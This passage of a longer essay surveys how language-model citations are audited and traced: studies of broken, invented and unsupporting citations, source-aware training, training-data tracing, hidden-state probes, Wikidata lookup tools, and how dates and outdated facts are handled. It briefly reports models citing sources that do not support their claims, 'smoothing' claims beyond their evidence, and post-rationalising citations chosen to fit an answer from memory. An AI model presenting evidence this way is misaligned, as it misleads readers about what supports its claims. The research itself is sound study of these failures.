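Silvello (2026), in *Data Citation for Large Language Models*, lists three functions of scholarly citation: verification, credit and provenance. These correspond to support, credit and origin in the list above. Silvello omits authority, perhaps because it belongs to the source and not to the act of citing it. Silvello also argues that research on citations in language models deals almost entirely with verification, and with documents instead of data.

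Data is harder to cite because the useful unit is so small. Silvello's example is the triple (Aspirin, treats, Headache), which has no author, title or date of its own. A model could write "according to Wikidata", but this merges millions of separate assertions. The citations for Peoria's population and Balzac's death would be identical, although the population figure comes from a census and the date of death might be one that the editors have rejected. The reader would not know which statement to open or which of its references to check.

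A better citation would identify the single statement and the source behind it. It would also identify the version, because anyone can edit Wikidata and the statement may have changed since the model read it. The same applies when a model selects some rows of a table or runs a query. Silvello wants the citation to identify those rows or that query, but knows of no current system that does this.

Credit is also complicated, because several people may have contributed to one number. The census takers counted Peoria's inhabitants, City Population published a rebased figure, and an editor entered the count in Wikidata. Silvello discusses schemes that give everyone who contributed to a source part of the credit for its later use. Such schemes would not help a reader judge the claim, but the people who collect data have an interest in them.

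Two existing formats record an assertion separately from its history. A nanopublication is a small data package containing one assertion, a separate account of the evidence or method behind it, and who published the package and when. It has its own identifier, so others can cite one fact without citing the whole database. PROV, a standard from the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), describes the history of almost anything in terms of entities, activities and agents. For Peoria, the population figure would be an entity, the census the activity that produced it, and the Census Bureau the responsible agent. City Population's figure would be a second entity, derived from the first.

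A Wikidata reference shows where to find support for a value, whereas a PROV record shows how the value originated. A model's link combines support and origin without distinguishing them. Silvello notes that developers have not built either format into the systems that supply language models with facts.

### How often the source supports the claim

Several teams have audited the citations that current systems produce. The easiest check is whether the cited page exists. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested the web addresses in answers from ten systems made by Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. A program requested each page and, if the request failed, looked for an old copy in the Wayback Machine, an archive of the web. Between 5% and 18% of the addresses did not work. Between 3% and 13% also had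 no archived copy, so the model had probably invented them. This is not certain, because the archive is incomplete.

This problem looks solvable. When Rao and colleagues gave three models a tool for checking addresses and let them correct their own answers, the share of addresses that failed fell below 1% for all three models, from as much as 16%.

A working link may still lead to a page that doesn't support the claim. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models by having them search the web and write reports with citations. For each sentence and each source cited for it, the study checked whether the link worked, whether the page was about the right subject, and whether it supported the facts in the sentence. A language model made the last two judgments, after being adjusted based on people's review of 50 to 100 of its decisions. For OpenAI's GPT-5.4,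 all the links worked and 94% of the pages were relevant, but only 48% supported the sentence. Across the commercial models, the share that supported the sentence ranged from 39% to 77%.

When Onweller and colleagues raised the limit on how many times a model could use its search tools from 2 to 150, the share of supported pairs fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. Links and relevance hardly changed. The researchers suggest that models confuse their sources when they have to combine too many.

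Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *DeepTRACE*, separate two questions that a single score can hide. They build two grids for each answer, with a row for every statement and a column for every source. One grid marks the sources that each statement cites, and the other marks the sources that in fact support it. Citation accuracy is the share of citations that also appear in the support grid:

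accuracy = citations that support their statement ÷ all citations

Thoroughness divides the same count of correct citations by all the supporting pairs, including those the answer didn't cite. In the paper's example, an answer has seven citations, four of them correct, and there are ten pairs in which a source supports a statement. Its accuracy is 4/7 and its thoroughness is 4/10. A cautious system that cites rarely might score well on accuracy but badly on thoroughness.

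They applied this to nine public systems in August 2025, with GPT-5 as the judge. Accuracy ranged from 31% for GPT-5 with ordinary web search to 79% for the same model in its deep research mode, which searches at length before it writes a report. The share of relevant statements that no listed source supported, whether or not the answer cited one, was 12.5% for GPT-5's deep research mode and 97.5% for Perplexity's.

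| Audit | Systems | Unit scored | Judge | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rao and colleagues | 10 models and research agents | One web address | A program and a web archive | 5–18% failed to open; 3–13% probably invented |
| Onweller and colleagues | 14 models with web search | One sentence with one cited source | A language model, adjusted after human review | 39–77% supported for commercial models; 24–51% for open ones |
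| Narayanan Venkit and colleagues | 9 public search and research systems | One statement with one source | GPT-5 | 31–79% of citations accurate |

Newer models have replaced most of those in the table, so today's rates probably differ. But Singha Roy and colleagues found "smoothed" claims in reports by Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT Sol 5.6, which shows that later systems still overstate what their evidence supports.

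Part of the explanation may be how these systems pass material along. In many, one model searches, another takes notes, and a third, the orchestrator, assembles the report. For three open systems, *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) compared what each model received with what it wrote. This study too used a language model as judge, whose verdict matched the human one on 76% of 50 sentences.

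Models that summarised a single document made mistakes in 1% to 15% of sentences, but a component of Nvidia's AI-Q that summarised several documents at once made mistakes in 62%. The orchestrator introduced 85% of the errors in AI-Q's final reports. About a third of these were inventions. In the rest, the material the orchestrator had received supported the sentence, but the citation was missing or incomplete. Simple changes, such as telling the orchestrator to avoid uncited notes, raised the share of properly cited sentences by about five percentage points.

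### Why the scores don't line up

Ranking systems by comparing percentages from different audits would be a mistake, because the choice to count whole responses or individual statements can by itself change the result dramatically. *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026) summarises an earlier audit by Wu and colleagues in which 50% to 90% of responses from seven models were not fully supported by their sources. For GPT-4o with web search, one of the better systems, only about 30% of individual statements lacked support. Both figures can be correct because one unsupported statement is enough to fail a whole response. If each statement had a 70% chance of support, independently of the others, a response with five statements would be fully supported only 17% of the time.

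The audits also treat awkward cases differently. Onweller and colleagues apply a citation at the end of a passage to all the uncited sentences before it. If the citation belongs only to the last sentence, the others will probably count as failures, so this rule may make the models look worse than they are. Narayanan Venkit and colleagues count only the citations in the statement itself. They also leave out pages their software couldn't open, about 15% of the total, whereas pages that fail to open are what Rao and colleagues count.

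Results also depend on the judge. In *DeepTRACE*, GPT-5's verdicts on 100 pairs correlated only moderately (0.62) with those of human annotators. Onweller and colleagues instructed their judge to fail a pair when it was uncertain, so a more lenient judge would have passed some of the pairs that theirs failed.

A system may cite different sources when asked the same question again. Pykälä and Kaski (2026), in *Self-Consistency of Entity Sets and Citations in a Deep Research System*, gave Google's deep research system one question about cybersecurity ten times. Its reports cited a median of 79 different web addresses each, but two reports typically had only one or two in common. This was one question put to one system, and the share of good citations might be stable even if the sources change. Still, a Wikidata reference stays with its statement until somebody changes it, whereas a model may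 give the next reader almost entirely different sources for the same answer.

Taken separately, the audits still show that systems can usually find a real page on the right subject but are much less reliable at finding one that contains the claim. In the broadest comparison, about three in four of the best commercial model's citations contained the claim. Models can therefore do what Premise 2 describes, but often don't.

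### What an auditable claim would add to a link

A reader who follows a plain link still has to find the relevant passage and work out how it supports the claim. In *From Fluent to Verifiable*, Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) propose that research systems record, for every claim, the passage and how it supports the claim. They argue that PROV and logs of a system's actions are not enough, because these record what the system did but not which evidence supports which conclusion.

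Their alternative is a graph with three kinds of node. A source node holds an address, an excerpt and a time. A reasoning node holds one step of inference and the name of the model that made it. A claim node holds an assertion and its place in the report. Links have labels such as "supports" and "contradicts", and each "supports" link has a strength between 0 and 1. For the claim that Peoria had more inhabitants than Tempe in April 2020, the graph would contain the two census excerpts, a reasoning node for the comparison of 190,985 with 180,587, and the claim itself.

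Four measures then apply to the whole report:

- coverage, the share of claims that a reader can trace back to a source;
- soundness, the share of citations in which the source supports the claim strongly enough;
- contradiction transparency, the share of conflicts between sources that the report discloses;
- audit effort, the average number of minutes that an expert needs to check a claim.

Coverage and soundness correspond roughly to what the audits already measure. The third is new and addresses the omission of contrary evidence, which ordinary citations can't reveal. But it only helps with sources the system has retrieved, and someone has to decide what counts as a conflict. A program that compared numbers would flag City Population's figure for Peoria and the census count as a contradiction, although one is a revision of the other.

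The graph is weak evidence of where a claim came from. A model could answer from memory, select a passage that agrees, and write a plausible reasoning step to connect them, and the graph would still score perfectly on coverage and soundness. Recording the excerpts as the system reads them would at least show which text the model was given, but the experiments with altered passages suggest that a model can be given a passage and still rely on memory.

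Rasheed and colleagues want the graph to account for each source's reliability, but their definition of a source node has no field for it and none of the four measures tests it, so the quiz website would count as much as a biography.

Audit effort is the measure closest to premise 4, since it measures how much work the record requires of the person judging the claim. Rasheed and colleagues propose to time experts, or to estimate the effort from the number of steps and sources behind a claim. The estimate is easier to obtain but could mislead, because a short chain that ends in a 300-page report may take longer to check than a long chain of brief excerpts.

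## Where a model's sources could be kept

Wikidata keeps a statement and its reference in one record, but a model's weights contain no such record. To meet premise 2, which requires a source for every claim, developers have to keep the link between claim and source somewhere. Researchers have tried three places: the model itself, which they trained to remember which document a fact came from; the training data, which they searched after the model answered; and outside databases that already store sources, including Wikidata, where the model can look facts up.

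### Training a model to name its documents

Khalifa, Wadden and colleagues (2024), in *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models*, gave each training document an identifier and trained a model to follow each answer with the identifier of the document that contains it. They first trained the model on documents with the identifiers included in the text, so it learned to predict the identifiers along with everything else. They then instruction-tuned it on questions paired with answers and identifiers. These questions covered only half of the documents. The main test used the other half, so the model had to recall links between facts and identifiers that it had seen only in the first stage.

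The documents were 100,000 short texts assembled from invented biographies. In one, Lora Johnston works at Microsoft Teams and Kyle Goodwin studied at Washington State University. Its identifier, "bro-goo-aus-joh", joins the first three letters of the surnames in the text.

When the identifier appeared only once, at the beginning or end of a document, the model cited poorly, probably because it had linked the identifier to the whole document and not to any single fact. Repeating the identifier after every sentence worked better, because this linked it to single facts, as Wikidata's references are. A small model, with 1.1 billion weights, then answered 88.8% of the test questions correctly, and its first choice of document was right for 47.3% of those correct answers. But the repetition lengthened the training text by about 80% and made the model worse at predicting ordinary prose.

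Huang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Cite Pretrain*, tried this on real documents. They used about 392 million tokens of text from Wikipedia, the wider web and scientific papers, together with a set of invented documents that the models could not have seen before. The titles served as identifiers. Adding the title to the end of each passage, which they call passive indexing, hardly helped. They therefore had language models write additional training text that practises the link in both directions:

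- From source to fact: the added text names a document, asks about a person or concept in it, and answers from its contents.
- From fact to source: the added text poses a question that draws on passages from several related documents, and each statement in the answer cites the title it came from.

This "active indexing" added about seven times as much text as the original collection contained. Instruction tuning on 1,000 examples from each of five sets of questions then taught the model to cite in its answers. When the model cites, the software lets it choose only among titles that exist, so it can't invent a document, though it can still choose the wrong one.

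For a model with 7 billion weights, the share of correct citations rose from 2.4% with passive indexing to 32.6% on questions about scientific papers and 24.4% on the invented documents. On the invented documents, training only from source to fact gave 12.6% and training only from fact to source gave 21.6%, so most of the gain there came from training from fact to source, the direction that citing requires. Larger models did better, up to the largest tested, which had 14 billion weights. These figures may be slightly too low, because the scoring accepts only one document per question even if another also contains the answer.

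A further test on the invented documents distinguishes remembering a title from being able to use it. The table shows how often the 7-billion-weight model's first choice of title was correct.

| What the model was given | Passive indexing | Passive indexing, more repetitions | Active indexing |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole document | 27.0% | 74.6% | 95.2% |
| Part of the document | 5.8% | 10.6% | 72.8% |
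| The question and the correct answer | 8.6% | 6.6% | 66.4% |
| The question and the model's own answer | 7.8% | 6.0% | 54.2% |

More repetition taught the model to recognise whole documents but didn't help it cite them for an answer. Active indexing helped with both. The 54.2% comes from a run that concentrated on the invented documents, so it can't be compared with the 24.4% above.

This work has all been done on a small scale. The training data of OLMo-2-32B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, contains 4.6 trillion tokens, roughly 12,000 times as many as the collection that Huang and colleagues indexed. At the same ratio of added text, active indexing would require another 32 trillion tokens. Khalifa and colleagues suggest reducing the work by attaching identifiers only to sources already known to be reliable, such as Wikipedia.

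### Facts that many documents share

Facts with several sources are probably a bigger problem than cost. Khalifa and colleagues left such facts to later work and arranged their collection so that each fact occurred in exactly one document. The correct citation was therefore also the document the model had learned the fact from. Few facts that people ask about occur in only one document. Peoria's census count might appear in an encyclopedia article, a government table and many property listings. A Wikidata statement could hold a reference to each of them, but a model trained on all of them would not have learned the number from any single one.

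In one of their experiments, when they copied facts into additional documents, the model answered more questions correctly but cited no better. This suggests that such repetition teaches the model facts but not their sources.

Huang and colleagues merge near-duplicate documents and let a statement cite several titles. For longer answers, they count a citation as correct if the document supports the claim. This is a sensible test of support, but it doesn't show whether the model learned the claim from that document. Only their invented documents come close to testing both, because the model had nowhere else to learn those facts.

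Titles can also be easy to guess. On questions drawn from Wikipedia, the 7-billion-weight model cited correctly 20.0% of the time without any indexing. Wikipedia's articles are mostly named after their subjects, so a model asked about Peoria could cite "Peoria, Arizona" without retaining anything about where it read the figure. But guessing doesn't explain every correct citation, because in the run on invented documents, about 40% of citations were correct even when dozens or hundreds of other titles resembled the answer more closely than the right one.

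Training on source addresses doesn't by itself produce a model that can cite them. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) placed the web domain, such as en.wikipedia.org, before each document for the first 90% of training and left it out for the rest. They wanted to make training more efficient, and their model with 1.6 billion weights needed a third less data to match the average test results of ordinary training. The weights were adjusted only for errors in predicting the document, not the address, so the model learned what kind of text follows an address but wasn't trained to name the address for a given text.

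The addresses did affect the model's answers. It scored 60.9% on a set of common-sense questions when the prompt began with the address of the trivia site factmonster.com and 53.6% when it began with that of the message board 4chan. The model had apparently learned something about which sites tend to have good answers, which is relevant to a source's authority. An invented address, factquizmaster.com, also improved results on general-knowledge questions, so the effect doesn't depend on recalling a real source.

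### Searching the training data afterwards

If developers still have the training data, they can look for a source after the model answers, without changing the model. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) does this for the OLMo models, whose training data is public. It finds the longest runs of words in an answer that also occur verbatim in the training data. It keeps those that are long and contain unusual words, about one for every 20 tokens of the answer, and retrieves up to ten documents for each. It then ranks the documents by how closely their vocabulary matches the question and answer. A sorted index of the 3.2 billion documents lets it process an answer of about 450 tokens in four and a half seconds.

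In one example, the model writes that the Space Needle "was built for the 1962 World Fair". The program highlights the phrase and lists training documents that contain it, usually with a link to the original web page. A reader can then check the context, because the same words may mean something different there. For example, a page warning against the mistaken belief that "Balzac died on 19 August 1850" would match a model's false claim exactly.

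A match proves that the wording was in the training data. Liu, Blanton and colleagues warn against treating the matching documents as causes of the answer, or as evidence or citations for it. If more than ten documents contain a phrase, the program picks ten at random, so the list for a widely repeated fact is only a sample.

The absence of a match proves even less, since the model may have reworded what it learned. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code with renamed variables. OLMoTrace did well on fragments of seven tokens, but on those longer than 15 it ranked the true source far lower than a rival method did. Each changed name breaks a long match into short pieces that many documents share. Paraphrase presumably has the same effect on prose.

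Influence methods try to measure causes directly. Ideally, researchers would remove a document, train the model again and see whether the answer changed, but that is far too expensive for a large model. Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, estimate the effect from the gradient, which describes how each weight would have to change to make a given text more probable. Their method, TrackStar, corrects and compresses the gradients of a training passage and of the model's answer, scales both to length 1, and multiplies them:

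influence(passage, answer) = g(passage) · g(answer)

The result is between −1 and 1. A high value means that learning the passage would move the weights in much the same direction as learning the answer.

TrackStar estimates which training passages most influenced a model's answer. Its developers tested it on a model with 8 billion weights and all 160 billion tokens of its training data, using facts such as the country where Carleton College is located. To check the estimates, they trained the finished model for one more step on each passage TrackStar found and measured how much more probable the right answer became. TrackStar found more influential passages than BM25, a standard search formula that compares words without using the model, but BM25 was better at finding passages that state the fact.

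So in the training data, as in a model's citations, the text that supports an answer may not be the text the answer came from. Many of the influential passages contained the fact, but others only made the answer more likely by reinforcing common names or types of relation. For instance, a page about other American colleges might make "USA" a more likely completion without mentioning Carleton. That page would be part of the answer's origin but useless as a reference. Chang and colleagues found that influence and support align more closely as models and their training data grow, so for today's much larger models the influential passages may more often be ones a reader would accept as sources.

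Both methods need the training data, which most companies don't publish. A company could run them on its own models, but outsiders could not check the results.

### Telling memory from context

A more modest question is whether an answer came from the model's weights or from a passage in its input. In *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, Brink, Boer and Ulmer (2026) try to determine this from the model's hidden states, the internal numbers it computes while generating text.

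To get examples in which the source was certain, they took passages from Wikipedia and tested whether a model could supply a name from the passage without seeing it. They removed the name if the model could supply it, so that the model had to remember it, and otherwise left a name in the passage for the model to read. They then trained a simple classifier, known as a probe, to tell from the model's hidden states whether it was remembering or reading. On three models with 7 to 8 billion weights, the best probes scored about 0.95 to 0.96 out of 1. Classifiers that saw only the text scored about 0.66, so most of the signal came from inside the model.

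This experiment doesn't depend on a conflict between memory and source, unlike the one in which Abbas and colleagues replaced years in the passages. However, each of its training examples had only one source available, and in ordinary use there are often two. When the model could answer a question from either memory or the passage, the probe classified 87.1% of the answers as coming from the passage, but it is unknown how many of those classifications were correct.

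In a harder test, the model already knew the answer and the passage contained the right words in an unrelated context. A simple version of the probe fell to a score of 0.72, and a more complex version did little better than chance. This situation closely resembles post-rationalisation, the case that matters most for citations.

The probe also can't identify which document a claim came from, only whether the model used memory or context. Each model needs its own probe, and training one requires access to the model's hidden states. The distinction is still useful, because the error rate rose by up to about 70% when a model relied on a misleading passage instead of the memory it needed, and by about 30% when it relied on memory although the answer was in the passage. Brink and colleagues suggest that a system could use the probe to detect when a model has ignored its evidence and then search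 again.

### Looking the fact up in Wikidata

A system that consults Wikidata before answering doesn't need to reconstruct a source, because editors have already attached one. Wikimedia Deutschland released two services for such systems in October 2025. One, from its Embedding Project, is a searchable copy of Wikidata's items. The other is a set of tools that a model can call through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), Anthropic's open standard for connecting models to outside software.

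Wikimedia Deutschland's *Toward Reliable Generative AIs* (2025) announced that developers could now refer to Wikidata as a source and that users could trace what a result is based on. Whether users can trace a result depends on which tool the model calls.

Suppose a user asks for the population of Peoria, Arizona. According to Wikidata's *MCP* page, as of August 2026, the model should first run a search that returns the number of the matching item. It can then call "get_statements" for an overview of the data about the city. That tool returns plain triples without qualifiers, references or deprecated values, so for the population the model receives only (Peoria, population, 190985).

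To get the date of the count and the reference to the census, the model has to call "get_statement_values" for that item and property. The page recommends this call when provenance or other context matters, but the triple looks like a complete answer even without the date.

The detailed tool also needs care, because its results include deprecated values. For Balzac, it would return both dates of death, and the model would need the rank to identify the one editors had rejected. PyPI's *Wikidata MCP*, which documents an earlier version, lists ranks among the equivalent tool's results, but the current page doesn't mention them.

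The earlier version also differed in that its overview tool included qualifiers, so a model that made only the quick call would still have received the date. The present tool's overview is shorter but omits the date. Wikimedia Deutschland's *Wikidata Textifier*, a service that turns items into text for language models, similarly omits references unless a developer asks for them, probably because the references of a well-documented item could take up much of a model's input.

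The searchable copy helps answer questions whose wording doesn't match an item's name. Wikidata's *Vector Database* explains that a program writes each item as text, with its name, description, statements and qualifiers. The entry for the writer Douglas Adams includes "novelist (start time: 1979)". As documented, this text includes no references. Another program converts the text into a vector, a long list of numbers that represents its meaning, and a search compares the question's vector with the items' vectors. The database covers about 30 million items that have a Wikipedia article, out of some 119 million in Wikidata.

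The lack of references here does limited harm, because a search returns only item numbers and scores, which Wikidata describes as starting points for further investigation. A program has to fetch the statements from Wikidata itself, where it can also request the references. The data there is current, while the searchable copy dates from September 2024. However, a user can't search by source, for example for all figures that come from a particular census.

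One proposed use of the database deserves more caution. It would take text a model has already written, find items with matching statements, and attach their references. The references might well support the text, but choosing them to fit what the model had already written would be post-rationalisation.

Wikimedia's *Wikidata MCP*, a conference session from 2026, presents the tools as a way to get "transparent, grounded responses". The tools make such responses possible because the detailed call returns a value, its date and its reference in one result, which a system can store next to the answer. The model still writes the sentence, and could copy the number wrongly or use one from its training. A program could avoid this by inserting the value and its reference directly from the result, at least for simple facts such as a population.

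### What each link can establish

| Where the link comes from | Does it show support? | Does it show origin? | What it requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained into the weights (Khalifa and colleagues; Huang and colleagues) | Often not: 24–33% of citations were correct for a 7-billion-weight model on real and invented documents | Only if a single document contains the fact | Additional training |
| Word-for-word matching (Liu, Blanton and colleagues) | Only once somebody reads the document | No, only that the wording was in the training data | The full training data |
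| Influence estimates (Chang and colleagues) | Not reliably | An estimate of which passages made the answer more likely | The training data and the weights |
| A probe of hidden states (Brink and colleagues) | No | Memory or context, but no document | Hidden states and a separate probe for each model |
| A lookup in Wikidata (Wikidata) | The reference is there to check, if the model requests it | What the model received, though not whether it used it | A call to the detailed tool |

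Only the lookup yields a record like Wikidata's, and people can correct it in the same way. If an editor replaces a poor reference, the next system to request the statement gets the better one. A link in the weights doesn't change until someone retrains the model, and readers can't inspect it by opening the weights.

Links in the weights may still be worth having as a fallback. Huang and colleagues used questions about the invented documents to compare a model that answered and cited from memory with a system that retrieved documents. When the search results were good, only the retrieval system was right in 38.6% of cases and only the memory model in 8.3%. When the results were mostly poor, the figures were 9.9% and 22.0%. Systems that combined the two generally did best, though not as well as if they had always chosen the better answer.

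## Which date a fact carries

Premise 3 requires a date for every claim, but any one claim has several dates, and an answer that shows the wrong one can make an old fact look current. Dating a claim may seem easier than finding its source, because a system that makes the detailed call to Wikidata receives the date 1 April 2020 together with Peoria's population.

### Four dates for one mayor

Suppose Hall became mayor of a city in 2019 and Price took over in January 2025. In December 2026, somebody asks a chatbot who the mayor is. The chatbot searches the web, and the newest page it finds, from March 2024, names Hall. The chatbot's language model was trained on text that ends in June 2024. Four kinds of date are then relevant to the claim that Hall is the mayor.

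| Date | Meaning | In this case | Where Wikidata keeps it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid time | The period in which the fact holds | 2019 to January 2025 | Qualifiers on the statement |
| Source date | When the source appeared or last changed | March 2024 | The reference |
| Retrieval date | When somebody looked the source up | December 2026 | The reference |
| Training cutoff | The latest date represented in the model's training data | June 2024 | No equivalent |

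Only the valid time settles whether Hall is still mayor. The other dates describe a document or a piece of software, though they may limit what the valid time could be. If the page was accurate when it appeared, Hall was mayor in March 2024, but it can't show what happened the following January. The retrieval date shows only that the page was still online on that day.

A source's date can be later than the date of its information. A site may display yesterday's date because somebody corrected a spelling mistake, and an article from March 2024 may repeat a list of officials from 2021.

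Database designers distinguish valid time, the period when a fact is true, from transaction time, the period when the database contains a record of it. If Price replaced Hall as mayor in January 2025 and an editor entered the change on 10 February, the record's valid time begins in January and its transaction time on 10 February. A database that keeps both can show that Price was mayor on 20 January and that anyone who consulted it that day would have found Hall listed as mayor. Wikidata keeps valid time in the statement and transaction time in the page's edit history.

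A training cutoff is closer to transaction time, because it marks the point after which nothing more went into the weights, but it is still a poor substitute. A copy of Wikidata made in June 2024 contains the latest version of each record as of that month, whereas a model's training data mixes pages from many years, and the older pages may outnumber the newer ones.

The chatbot could word its answer in many ways, and each reports a different date.

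| Wording in December 2026 | Date it reports | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| "Hall is the mayor." | None | False, with no warning |
| "As of December 2026, Hall is the mayor." | The date of the question, presented as valid time | False, and looks freshly checked |
| "Hall is the mayor (page retrieved December 2026)." | Retrieval date | False, and suggests recent evidence |
| "Hall has been mayor since 2019." | Start of valid time | False, although the year is right, because the tense implies that the term continues |
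| "Hall took office in 2019." | Start of valid time | True, but misleading as an answer to this question |
| "As of my training cutoff in June 2024, Hall was mayor." | Training cutoff | True here, but the evidence dates from March |
| "A page from March 2024 names Hall as mayor." | Source date | True, and shows the age of the evidence |
| "Hall was mayor from 2019 to January 2025." | The whole valid time | True, but requires a source from after the handover |

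A checker that compared the first sentence with the page would find it supported, because the page names Hall as mayor. Premise 2 can therefore hold for a claim that is nearly two years out of date. The second wording is the worst because it attaches a date to the error. Adding a date to every claim would do harm if systems just used today's date.

### How Wikidata records when a fact held

Wikidata would describe the two mayors in two statements:

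(the city, head of government, Hall) [start time: 2019, end time: January 2025]

(the city, head of government, Price) [start time: January 2025]

"Start time" and "end time" mark when a statement begins and ceases to hold. "Point in time" gives a single moment instead. It suits a measurement such as a census count and doesn't imply that the population changed right afterward. Falquet and Aljalbout point out that editors can express the same period in several ways, such as a start time with a duration. A program that looks only for end times would treat such a statement as open-ended.

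Some qualifiers contain dates that are unrelated to when the statement is true. In one of Falquet and Aljalbout's examples, a statement gives 1.7.2 as a version number of the program Terraform, with the publication date 31 January 2024. That is the day the version came out, not the date of the source or the period in which the statement is true.

The qualifiers "earliest date" and "latest date" give the limits within which a single uncertain date falls, though they also look like the start and end of a period. Wikidata gives Plato's date of birth as the 420s BCE, with 428 BCE as the earliest date and 427 BCE as the latest, meaning that he was born on one unknown day within those years. A validity period, by contrast, covers every day between its limits. A program that confused the two could conclude either that Plato's birth lasted two years or that Hall was mayor for one unidentified day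 between 2019 and 2025.

Related qualifiers express this uncertainty about when a period began or ended. The page from March 2024 shows that Hall's term had begun by then and had not yet ended, which Wikidata can record as "latest start date: March 2024" and "earliest end date: March 2024". These qualifiers would suit language models well, because a dated source normally establishes that a fact held at one moment, but not when it began or stopped being true.

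Many statements have no time qualifier at all, and Falquet and Aljalbout show that the gap can have different meanings:

- The location of the 1969 Woodstock festival has no date because it can't change.
- The Eiffel Tower's three floors have no date because the number has applied, so far, for the whole life of the tower.
- The Aletsch Glacier's thickness of 900 metres has no date although glaciers grow and shrink, so the figure is presumably just the current one.

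An editor may also have left the field empty because they were in a hurry or didn't know what to enter. The record doesn't show which of these cases applies, so a reader has to rely on general knowledge about festivals, towers and glaciers. A language model could probably supply that knowledge quite well, but it would be guessing the valid time rather than reading it from the data.

An empty end date is riskier still. Falquet and Aljalbout note that it typically stands for a period without limit, and many programs rely on this. *Harnessing Temporal Databases for Systematic Evaluation of Factual Time-Sensitive Question-Answering in LLMs* (Kim, Wang and colleagues, 2025), for example, finds current office-holders by selecting the rows that have no end date. This works only if somebody adds the end date promptly. Until an editor records the handover of January 2025, Hall's statement has a start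 date and no end date, like that of a mayor still in office. Editors can enter "no value" to state that a term has not ended, but that entry can also go out of date.

A missing end date is therefore weak evidence that a fact still holds unless somebody would probably have recorded its end. That is a reasonable assumption for the president of the United States but much less so for the mayor of a small town.

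### A fact as a function of time

The two mayors can also be written as one fact whose value depends on the date. Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Forgetting*, define a fact by an entity e, such as a city, and a relation r, such as "head of government". Each holder hᵢ has a tenure that runs from startᵢ to endᵢ, and the correct answer at time t is

answer(e, r, t) = hᵢ when startᵢ ≤ t < endᵢ

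A tenure includes its start date but not its end date, so on the day of a handover only the new holder counts. The function has no value during a vacancy between two tenures, and Elbadry and colleagues leave those dates out of their test.

A fact has "drifted" for a particular model if

answer(e, r, training cutoff) ≠ answer(e, r, now)

In the example, the function gives Hall for June 2024 and Price for December 2026, so the fact has drifted for a model with a cutoff in June 2024, but not for one with a cutoff in March 2025. Whether a fact is out of date depends on the model's cutoff as well as on changes in the world.

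Elbadry and colleagues took 1,342 facts from a copy of Wikidata dated 27 April 2026. The facts cover heads of government, head coaches, chairpersons and owners, which change often and which Wikidata usually dates to the day. They turned these facts into 3,511 questions about the years 2010 to 2026 and put them to six open models with 2 to 9 billion weights and cutoffs between September 2022 and June 2024. They sorted the answers into five main states, illustrated here with answers from Llama 2, whose cutoff is September 2022.

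| State | Has the fact changed since the cutoff? | Whom the model names | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable-correct | No | The right holder | Chair of the Bank of England in 2014: Carney |
| Anachronism | No | Somebody whose tenure ended before the cutoff | Owner of Dynabook in 2020: Toshiba instead of Sharp |
| Stale recall | Yes | Somebody whose tenure ended before the cutoff | Coach of Paris Saint-Germain in 2026: Tuchel instead of Luis Enrique |
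| Obsolete-current | Yes | The holder at the cutoff | Governor of Pennsylvania in 2024: Wolf instead of Shapiro |
| Confabulation | Yes | Nobody on the list of holders | Coach of NK Lokomotiva in 2026: Bilić instead of Jelavić |

These states affect whether a model's remembered facts can be dated by its training cutoff. "As of September 2022, the governor of Pennsylvania was Wolf" is true, but "As of September 2022, the coach of Paris Saint-Germain was Tuchel" is false, because Tuchel had already left. Across the six models, Elbadry and colleagues counted 396 obsolete-current answers, like the first example, and 454 stale recalls, like the second. So when a model named a real former holder of a position that had since changed hands, the cutoff would have been the wrong date more than half the time. They also counted 2,139 confabulations, for which no date would have been right. Larger models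 would presumably invent fewer names, since many of the questions concern obscure clubs and officials.

The usual ways of detecting doubtful answers work poorly on these errors. Many rely on the model's uncertainty, measured by how widely it spreads probability over possible answers. Elbadry and colleagues found that 31% of stale recalls were more confident than the median correct answer. This makes sense if the model learned the outdated name and is recalling it accurately. Asking the same question several times doesn't help either, because the model tends to repeat it.

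They then trained a probe on hidden states to recognise drifted facts, much as Brink and colleagues used one to tell memory from context. Its score is the chance that it ranks a random drifted case above a random undrifted one, so guessing would score 0.5. The probe scored between 0.83 and 0.95 depending on the model, while the existing methods averaged between 0.49 and 0.57.

A model can't have learned from its training data that a coach left after the data ended, so the probe must respond to something that tends to accompany later changes. One candidate is the year in the question, since a fact is more likely to have changed by 2026 than by 2023. Elbadry and colleagues reduced the year's influence by testing only on years after each model's cutoff, which lowered the scores by 0.07 on average.

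They also gave identical questions to pairs of models, choosing facts that had changed between the two cutoffs. The model with the earlier cutoff received the higher drift score in at least 97.5% of comparisons. They conclude that the probe measures what each model knows. But a question about 2024 is further past a 2022 cutoff than a 2023 one, so the probe could still be measuring how far the question's date is past the model's cutoff. Such a score would be a useful warning, but it would not show that this particular coach had left.

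A probe can only suggest that a fact may have changed, not when it was true. The model also seems to make little use of the signal the probe detects. When Elbadry and colleagues removed that signal from Llama 2's hidden states, none of 300 answers changed.

### Two answers in the same weights

A model can give an outdated answer even when it has the newer fact. Training text from several years can leave it with both the old and the new holder of an office, much as Wikidata keeps a statement for each. *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer* (Hossain, Saha and colleagues, 2026) measures how often a model has the newer fact but gives the older one.

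The data are 8,746 handovers from Wikidata between 2010 and 2024, including changes of head of state, chief executive and head coach, in which the new term began directly after the old one ended. For each handover, a model was given the question "Who is the [role] of [subject]?" and then the same question with a date from the new holder's term, "As of [date], who was …?" A conflict is a case in which the model gives the old holder's name a higher probability than the new holder's without the date, but a lower one with it.

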